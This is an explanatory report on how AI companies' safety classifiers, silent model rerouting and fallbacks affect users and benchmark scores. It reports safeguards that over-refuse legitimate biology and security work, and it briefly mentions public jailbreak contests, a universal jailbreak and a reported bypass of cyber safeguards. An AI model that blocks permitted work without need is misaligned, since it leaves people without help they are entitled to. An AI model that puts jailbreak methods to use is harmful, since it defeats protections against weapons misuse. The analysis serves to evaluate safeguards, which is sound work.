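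Anthropic also invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total on it over a week. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged a *universal* jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Enough skilled effort can break any classifier of this kind. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

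Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, an attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each answer with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
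| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computing overhead. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The evidence on robustness is weaker because so few serious attacks were found. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious attacks on average, so finding one doesn't show that the final design is stronger than the third. It is probably stronger than the first design, but the numbers are small there too, with 3.7 attacks expected at the first design's rate and one found.

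Anthropic also describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the uncertain figure from the 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes every flagged request, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

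### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier is usually wrong when it flags something, if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of about 1,095 flags are correct, or roughly 9%. In general,

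$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ is the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a user who sends 50 of them has about a 5% chance of being flagged at least once, because the chance that all 50 pass is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. The next table uses invented numbers to show what could happen if the developer moved the threshold.

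| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are correct | Chance of a false flag in 50 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 5% |
| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 39% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 4 more harmful requests and interrupts about 9,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on the stakes. If a missed harmful request does damage $H$ and a false flag does damage $N$, the product should step in whenever the chance of harm is above

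$$\frac{N}{N+H}$$

If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the classifier's threshold for stepping in is about a 0.1% chance of harm. At that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless. The ratio could be far higher for requests for help with a biological weapon. Falling back to another model makes a false flag less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, so it justifies a lower threshold than a refusal would.

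The calculation for 50 requests assumes that false flags occur at random, but they don't. If the 0.1% all fell on the 2% of requests that concern computer security, the classifier would wrongly flag 5% of those requests. A security engineer who sent 50 of them would have a 92% chance of at least one false flag, and a user who sent none would have no false flags.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch, but security specialists had a very different experience. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. These individual complaints don't show how often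 this happens, but they are what one would expect when the threshold is low and people's work falls close to it.

### Rewriting the rules for biology

Fable 5 originally blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) says this was deliberate. The company's tests suggested that the model could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon, and refining the classifier before launch would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The broad block let people use Fable 5 for other subjects straight away, but it disadvantaged those who wanted the model for biology.

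In biology, harmful requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because useful research can involve dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore blocks both clearly harmful requests and *dual-use* ones, which could serve useful or harmful purposes.

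Beyond these, it blocks a *safety margin* of requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary. The margin catches dangerous requests that the classifier scores slightly too low. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also limits the damage from some jailbreaks, since a user who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that is probably harmless.

In the weeks before the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons,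 and health professionals could use it for more clinical work.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it would give vetted researchers access.

The 85% figure measures how much less often the classifier stepped in, not how many dangerous requests the new version misses. A developer can cut false positives by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more dangerous requests. It is better to train a classifier that separates the two groups more accurately, and Anthropic says the new one is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. In the invented example, cutting false flags from 1,000 to 150 while still catching 95 harmful requests would raise the share of correct flags from 9% to 39%.

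Many of the earlier false positives came from the rules the classifier was trained on. If the rules cover nearly all of biology, a classifier that flags a question about cholesterol is applying them correctly. More training on the same rules would have made it better at blocking such questions, so Anthropic had to change the rules first.

Retraining can also increase false positives. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By September, Anthropic's list of the categories with the lowest false-positive rates on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 included biology but not cybersecurity.

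Users can report a false positive because they notice when the assistant won't help with something harmless, but people who get dangerous help are unlikely to report that the classifier missed it. Anthropic looks for some of these misses by asking Claude to assess each conversation right after it replies (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

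On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself make mistakes. The false-positive rate was 1%, which would be high for a system that interrupts users but is more tolerable for one that helps reviewers decide what to read first. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

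### Moving the boundary inside the model

A developer can also train the answering model itself to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from accounts that look risky, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

Treating these users differently makes sense under the base-rate formula. If 1 in 100 requests from flagged accounts were harmful, instead of 1 in 10,000, the same classifier with the same threshold would be right in about 91% of its flags instead of 9%. A stricter boundary for these accounts catches more misuse for each harmless request it blocks, and most other users never encounter it. But a person whose account OpenAI has flagged by mistake will get refusals that other people don't get for the same question. Anthropic also uses account trust signals as it refines its classifiers.

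A model that handles refusals can respond more selectively than a classifier that only allows or blocks. It could tell the shop owner how to close the security hole without explaining how to exploit it. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

The drawback is that an attacker who manipulates the model also manipulates its safeguard. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude's own training stopped only 14% of the jailbreak prompts, and the external classifiers stopped most of the others. Astra is much newer, and OpenAI says it resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company still runs separate classifiers alongside it.

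The two kinds of safeguard also differ in how easily a developer can correct them. Anthropic changed what Fable 5 would answer about biology by retraining a separate classifier rather than Fable 5 itself. If Astra's stricter boundary covers too much, OpenAI can stop applying it to some accounts, but changing which requests it covers would probably require retraining Astra.

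## When does a safety trigger change which model answers?

When a safety check flags a message, the product can refuse to answer or hand the message to another model. *Safety routing* means choosing a model because a request looks sensitive or dangerous. OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in September 2025 and extended it to suspected hacking in Codex in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with automatic fallbacks in June 2026. The two companies targeted different dangers and sent flagged messages to different kinds of model.

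### ChatGPT and emotional conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send conversations to a different model in moments of "acute distress". Earlier that year, it had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o that, according to The Decoder, had affirmed destructive emotions, even suicidal ones. Many people still remained attached to GPT-4o, and some thought of it as a friend.

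Users soon found that the switch happened much more widely. One user, Lex, published a technical review of which model answered which prompts, and others got similar results. Emotional or personal messages often went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety even when they were harmless, and so did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. A second label, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to appear when a prompt might be asking for something illegal. These tests are good evidence that harmless messages could trigger a switch, but they don't measure how often this happened in ordinary use, because the testers chose the prompts.

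Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28 that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. He said the router chose a model for each message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

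That was weak notice, because people had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask. The router also routes each message separately, so the model that answers their question may not be the one that wrote the reply that made them suspicious.

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying subscribers were furious because ChatGPT sometimes overrode their choice of model and they couldn't turn this off. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children.

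The subscribers had a point. Someone who writes about a parent's death isn't necessarily in danger, and may have chosen GPT-4o for its manner. But an opt-out would probably have failed the people the router was meant to protect, because the users most attached to GPT-4o were the most likely to opt out. A visible notice would have addressed much of the complaint with little loss of safety.

OpenAI kept safety routing when it ended automatic switching to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers. This makes sense because a user who wants a better answer can select a slower model, but a person in crisis is unlikely to look for a more careful one.

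### Codex and suspected hacking

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

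OpenAI monitored prompts, replies and the model's use of tools, routed some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and recorded strikes against accounts. In its analysis, the most serious danger came from sustained campaigns, which are hard to recognise from a single request. For example, an account that scans thousands of strangers' servers for weaknesses is more worrying than one that scans a single server as routine maintenance, even if each request looks much the same.

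On February 12 a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and posted the result on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The log listed a version of GPT-5.2 as the model that responded. The switch happened again even though the subscriber had since verified their identity with OpenAI. The log is strong evidence of a switch, but it doesn't show why it happened.

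A bug apparently caused some of the February switches. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, one commenter wrote that it had led OpenAI to flag some users wrongly, and that the company seemed to have fixed it. This account is second-hand and includes no numbers. Another commenter objected that charging for one model and running a worse one without consent was "stealing".

The bug can't explain all the mistaken flags, because users kept reporting them. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* collects reports from April, including one from a user tidying up an ordinary interface and another from a user working on a machine-learning competition. OpenAI staff replied to the first user that the report would help them tune the classifier.

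OpenAI improved its notice to users during this period. In February, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a message, apparently from the company, about plans to tell people when Codex rerouted their requests. By the time Vaughan summarised OpenAI's documentation, Codex showed a notice when it moved a request to GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, Codex could reroute every request from an account until the user got trusted access or the restriction ended.

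The forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions* reports that subscribers can no longer select either model in Codex. OpenAI introduced a different procedure for GPT-5.6, which was released in June. Codex pauses a flagged request for an additional check, then either continues or tells the user that it can't show the content. It may offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but it does not switch to Luna silently.

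After an account makes many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything that account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. Activity in Codex can also trigger checks in ChatGPT. Some automatic rerouting remains, since OpenAI still lists a switch to a fallback model among the safety messages its approved security customers may see.

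In the API, a safety trigger usually causes an error and, after enough suspicious activity, a suspension. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes these rules for models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If a customer's software labels each end user with an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without those labels, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one person's requests could cut off a company's service. A suspension lasts seven days unless OpenAI's support staff lift it sooner.

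API customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data can also get errors on individual requests, sometimes in the middle of a streamed reply.

### Claude's fallbacks

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, flagged biology and cybersecurity requests both fell back to Opus 4.8 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Under Anthropic's current rules, what happens to a flagged request depends on its subject and the model the user chose.

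| Trigger | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Charge if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback | Yes |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Yes |

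Frontier model development here means a narrow set of tasks in building the most advanced language models, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips. Extracting the reasoning means getting the model to write out its internal thinking, which a competitor could use to train another model. Anthropic's help page lists Opus as the fallback for such requests to Fable, but in the API documentation Anthropic recommends no fallback model for them and advises developers to change the prompt.

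Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and subject according to what the model can do, so Fable doesn't simply fall back to the newest Opus. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* doesn't list Opus 5.5 among the permitted fallbacks. Opus 5 can take over Fable's biology questions because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5 doesn't take over the hacking questions, for which it has its own fallback. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's.

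The choice of surface matters as well:

| Rule | Claude apps | Claude API |
|---|---|---|
| What happens by default | A fallback model answers, where the rules provide one | The request returns a refusal |
| Opting in or out | Users can turn switching off; a flag then pauses the conversation | Developers have to turn fallbacks on |
| How long the switch lasts | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back | About an hour for that conversation |
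| Notice | A message, and the model's name on the reply | The model's name in the response data |
| Price of the fallback answer | The answering model's rates | The answering model's rates |

In the API, Anthropic tells the developer which model answered, and the developer decides whether to tell the user. Someone using Fable 5 through another company's app may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 without seeing a notice.

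The fallback model can continue a streamed reply from where the first model stopped. If the developer requested the reply in one piece, the fallback model starts over without receiving the first model's attempt. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, several agents may work on parts of one project. According to Bricken and colleagues, only the agent that runs into a refusal moves to Opus, so the program can contain work by two models even if the main session stays on Fable 5.

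Switching models in a long conversation is normally expensive because the new model can't use the old model's cache, which stores the processing of earlier messages. At launch, storing text in a new model's cache cost at least 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it back cost a tenth of the ordinary price. Anthropic charged fallbacks at the reading rate, so moving a conversation with 100,000 cached tokens to Opus cost the same as 10,000 ordinary input tokens instead of at least 125,000.

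### A more careful model or a less capable one

ChatGPT switches distressed users to a model that OpenAI considers better suited to the conversation, whereas Claude switches users who want to build an exploit to a model that Anthropic considers worse at that task.

ChatGPT's approach works only if the substitute model behaves well. If that model misreads a suicidal message, switching to it hasn't helped. Claude's approach depends less on the substitute's behavior, because its limited capabilities provide some of the protection. An attacker who gets past Opus 4.8's safeguards can still get only as much help as Opus 4.8 is able to give.

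The two methods would be hard to swap. A weaker model would probably be worse at recognising that a user is in danger, and a more careful model with Fable 5's abilities could still help build a weapon if somebody manipulated it.

False triggers also affect users differently. A ChatGPT user who accidentally triggers the router may get an answer from a stronger reasoning model and dislike its tone, while a Claude user whose harmless request triggers a fallback gets a weaker model that may not be able to finish the task.

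A switch like Claude's works only if the substitute is less capable at the dangerous task in particular. The evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. OpenAI tested models on attacks against simulated networks and counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The system card has results for both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2's thinking version on 11 scenarios, of which GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10 and GPT-5.2 solved 7.

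The security company Irregular got different results. In its tests, GPT-5.2's thinking version succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also scored higher on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 80% to 72%, and both models scored 53% on evading detection. Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, customers who lost access to the newer GPT-5.3-Codex had reason to question how much danger the switch had prevented.

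### Is a fallback better than a refusal?

Let $p$ be the share of flagged requests that are really harmful. Let $s$ be the benefit to a harmless user of getting the weaker model's answer instead of none, and $h$ the extra damage that a harmful user can do with that answer. A fallback is better than a refusal when

$$(1-p)\,s > p\,h$$

In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged about 1,000 harmless requests for every 95 harmful ones. At that ratio, a fallback is better than a refusal as long as $h$ is less than about 10.5 times $s$. Serious help with a biological weapon would do far more damage than that, but $h$ includes only what the attacker gains compared with a refusal. Anyone refused by Fable 5 can send the same message to an Opus model by hand. If the attacker already has that option, $h$ is close to zero and refusing achieves very little.

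A hidden fallback can be worse than a refusal, which is a good argument for showing users when one happens. Suppose a shop owner asks a coding assistant to find the security flaw that let an intruder in, and the product quietly passes the job to a weaker model that finds nothing. The owner may conclude that the code is safe, whereas a refusal would have been a reason to ask somebody else. Early users of GPT-5.3-Codex faced this risk. Claude's fallback notice reduces it, though the user still has to judge how much weaker the substitute is at that job.

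Security workers complain that they get flagged constantly. Anthropic tells people who use Fable for routine security tasks to expect high fallback rates. The switch to the fallback model lasts beyond the flagged message, so an engineer can lose more than one good answer to a single mistaken flag.

Complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were at least as strong. Vaughan (2026) lists a report that the model's classifiers made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. Another user reported a flag on authorised defensive work in July. But GPT-5.6 delayed or blocked flagged requests and left users to retry them. These complaints are therefore a better argument against frequent flags than against fallbacks, which might have interrupted the work less.

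Professional biologists' questions about virology or molecular design still go to Opus 5, which can't replace the stronger model. They may also have to pay for the blocked request as well as the answer from Opus 5. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. It now charges for them in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. A security engineer whose request is blocked before any output still pays only for the fallback answer.

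Anthropic says it chose these categories for their low false-positive rates. But flagging a virologist's legitimate question about a dangerous virus may count as correct under the classifier's rules, even though it disadvantages the virologist.

For some software, refusing is a better default than switching models. A company that has tested its medical app with one model may prefer an error to an answer from an untested model. Anthropic's API allows refusals without a fallback, and lets developers who want fallbacks name the substitute models.

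In a consumer app, falling back to a weaker model is probably better than refusing if the user can see the switch and reverse it. But the fallback still doesn't give a professional the stronger model's help.

### Trusted access

A *trusted access* programme lifts some guardrails for users the company has vetted. OpenAI launched one for cybersecurity on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. It vets users because the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it.

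The earlier argument for stricter treatment of risky accounts also supports looser treatment of lower-risk ones. If harmful requests are rarer among verified security workers than among other users who ask about hacking, loosening the threshold for the verified workers reduces safety less than loosening it for the others.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and for research on vulnerabilities. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer security requests from users with Blue. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Only businesses can apply for Red, so an independent researcher generally can't get the newest models with fewer refusals.

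OpenAI says individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The key is a sensible precaution because a stolen account with fewer guardrails would be valuable to an attacker. Some customers find the checks intrusive. One complained in the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* about having to supply government identification and a video selfie on top of paying $2,400 a year.

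Approved users still have to turn Daybreak on, and the product may still block, slow or reroute their requests. A security company can't extend its reduced restrictions to its customers. After a technical fault in its verification process, separate from the February bug, OpenAI withdrew Blue access from the affected users, apologised and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program doesn't yet include Opus 5.5, but organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through it can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. Verified defenders may therefore have to use an older model if they want looser rules. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research. Anthropic tells developers that approved users of Mythos 5 also avoid the safety classifiers that can decline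 requests to Fable 5.

These programmes suit people who work on security or biology every week. The shop owner, who has one break-in to investigate, is unlikely to buy a security key and wait for approval before asking about a page of logs. For occasional users, the quality of the fallback model matters much more than the terms of trusted access.

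## What does a benchmark score measure when more than one model answered?

Once a router or a fallback can bring in a second model, a product's score depends on how good each model is and on which requests each model gets. The chance that the product gives answer $a$ to request $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_m P(m \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, m)$$

$P(m \mid x)$ is the chance that request $x$ reaches model $m$, and $P(a \mid x, m)$ is the chance that this model then gives answer $a$. The product's behavior is a mixture of its models' behaviors. In its system card, Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall tendencies as "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8".

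How often each model answers depends on the request. Opus 4.8 will almost never answer if the shop owner asks Fable 5 to draft a returns policy, but it almost always will if the owner asks for a working exploit for the hole in the shop's software. We can therefore only give each model's share of the answers as an average over a particular set of requests, such as a benchmark.

### The missing points on Terminal-Bench

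The best published data for checking the formula come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 (the bare model) scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task after a safety refusal.

If fallbacks struck at random and each model did as well as it usually does, Fable 5's score would be a weighted average of the other two:

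$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 = 86.9$$

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. If the trials without a fallback scored 88%, like Mythos 5, the trials with a fallback must have scored about 70%, well below either model's score on the whole benchmark.

It is tempting to conclude that the flagged tasks were simply harder. But Mythos 5 attempted the same tasks, so its 88.0% already includes any that are hard for every model. Suppose Mythos 5 solved only 80% of the flagged tasks. It must then have solved about 90% of the others to reach 88.0% overall, and Fable 5's trials with a fallback must have scored about 62%, not 70%. The shortfall on those trials stays the same, because

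$$\text{points lost} = r \times g$$

where $r$ is the share of trials with a fallback and $g$ is how much worse those trials went than they would have gone with the bare model. Fable 5 lost 3.7 points and $r$ was 0.209, so $g$ was 17.7 points. The weighted average assumes 5.3 points, Mythos 5's ordinary lead over Opus 4.8.

Difficulty can still explain the result if the flagged tasks were hard for Opus 4.8 in particular. That is plausible because the classifiers detect security work, where the two models differ most. In a test of writing exploits from known Firefox crashes, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The overall lead of 5.3 points also fits this explanation, since it could come from a lead of 17.7 points on flagged tasks and about 2 points on the rest.

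The timing of the switch may also matter, because Opus 4.8 takes over a half-finished job and has to work out what the first model was doing. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, ran Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks. Among the refusals that came after the model had started its analysis, the typical one came after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. This explanation is less certain, because a good start could equally help the second model.

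The gap could also be partly luck. With 445 trials for each configuration, the sampling error of the 2.6-point gap is roughly two points if the trials are independent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

A later test gave a similar result. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from a company that tests models on professional tasks, reports a Terminal-Bench score of 85.02% for the newer model, or 79.03% if every task that involved a fallback counts as a failure. Fallbacks occurred in 23 of the 267 tasks. The scores differ by 16 tasks, so the product solved 16 of those 23, or 70%, compared with 86% of the others. The match with the estimate for Fable 5 is partly a coincidence, because 23 tasks is a small number and Vals AI used Opus 5 as well as Opus 4.8 for fallbacks. Still, this second result makes luck a less convincing explanation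 for the whole gap. To separate the other two explanations, somebody would have to compare Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and the combination on exactly the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers flagged.

### How often the second model answers

Fallback rates for Fable 5 range from almost none to nearly all, depending on the work:

| Workload | Share with a fallback or flag | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, office and professional tasks | 2% | tasks |
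| Ordinary use at launch, Anthropic's estimate | under 5% | sessions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten benchmarks | about 8% | tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 9% | tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | trials |
| Anthropic's misuse audit, with deliberate attempts to get harmful help | over half | transcripts |
| ExploitBench, attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 407 of 410 (99%) | attempts |

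The figures for the Index and Humanity's Last Exam come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models. The GDPval-AA figure comes from the same company's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the rest come from Anthropic.

The rows are only roughly comparable because of their units. A session can contain one question or a day's programming, and a long task gives the classifiers more chances to trigger.

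Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. Its benchmark results support this for tasks that rarely trigger the classifiers. Both configurations scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests ordinary computer use, and 61.7% on Toolathlon, which tests the use of office and business software. The 5% estimate is probably too high, if anything, for a company that wants help with spreadsheets, and it is useless for one that analyses malware.

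A separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 would mean little. In this benchmark, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. Reconstructing a program from its compiled form is also a technique for attacking software, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers block it. Anthropic therefore published a range of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, but nothing for Fable 5. A Fable 5 test would have measured mostly Opus 4.8 with fallbacks on, or the classifiers with fallbacks off.

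Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its cybersecurity results for the same reason. Its launch announcement does chart Fable 5 on cyber tasks, but for that test the company set the product to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress. Depending on that setting, Fable 5's ability to attack software is either zero or about equal to Opus 4.8's. Neither result describes the underlying model, which captured 78% of the available goals on ExploitBench, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8.

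On FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, Mythos 5 scored 88.9% without tools. Anthropic says that Fable 5 did worse because the biology classifiers flagged the images, and that its vision was no weaker, but doesn't give Fable 5's score.

### One run, several scores

Independent testers couldn't use Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to handle questions that Fable 5 refused to answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes their choices, which affected scores most on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

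The difference between those scores is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in place of Fable 5, about 38 of the 93 points. Yet the combined score was within a point of the 94.1% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5. The two models are about equally good on GPQA Diamond, so the total hardly depends on which one answers. A high score with fallbacks is therefore poor evidence that the named model produced the answers.

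An average across benchmarks can hide how refusals affect scores in a particular subject. Vals AI's overall index for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures, so a customer who read only the index would not learn what happens to science questions.

SRE Bench shows how many answers one run can give. The abbreviation SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. When Vals AI tested Fable 5.1, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback:

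| How to count the 262 tasks | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, fallbacks allowed | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| All tasks, fallbacks counted as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Only tasks without a fallback | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |
| Only tasks with a fallback | 32 of 195 | 16.4% |

Vals AI published the first two scores and the number of tasks with a fallback, and the other two scores can be calculated from them. The 41.8% is the only one of the four that comes from Fable 5.1 alone on tasks it was allowed to finish. But it covers a quarter of the benchmark, and those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest, so it can't be compared with another model's score on all 262 tasks.

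Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, handled this problem better. It compared the models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, where Fable 5 passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. Because all three faced the same tasks, the comparison is fair for that kind of work. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that a fallback diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These numbers don't quite fit the article's statement that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. A weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% equals 22.0% only if about 15% of tasks were diverted, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

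In biology, too few tasks may remain to compare scores. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP, one of LatchBio's benchmarks. LatchBio didn't conclude from the numbers whether Fable 5.1 was better than Opus 5, because the sample had shrunk and the remaining problems differed in difficulty. It compared individual answers instead and found that Fable 5.1 corrected several of Opus 5's mistakes. Those answers are useful evidence about how Fable 5.1 reasons, but a few chosen examples can't show how often it reasons better than Opus 5.

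LatchBio also found that refusals depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tasks and runs its commands. On SpatialBench-Verified, which tests the analysis of gene activity in tissue samples, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. For Opus 5 the pattern was mostly the reverse. The mixture of models behind a score therefore depends on the harness as well as the question, and a refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the tester names the harness.

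The scoring rule can change which model ranks first. Vals AI (2026) tested Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Opus 5 scored 84.64% when the fallback's answers counted and 81.27% when fallbacks were scored as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% and 79.03% under the same two rules, so it leads by one task under the first and trails by six under the second. Neither gap is large enough to show that one model is better at coding, but a leaderboard still ranks one above the other.

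### How scores move between names

Anthropic's system card lists scores of 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests how well models fix real problems in software projects. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gave 80.3% as Fable 5's score, and OODA Loop repeated this in a summary under the same title.

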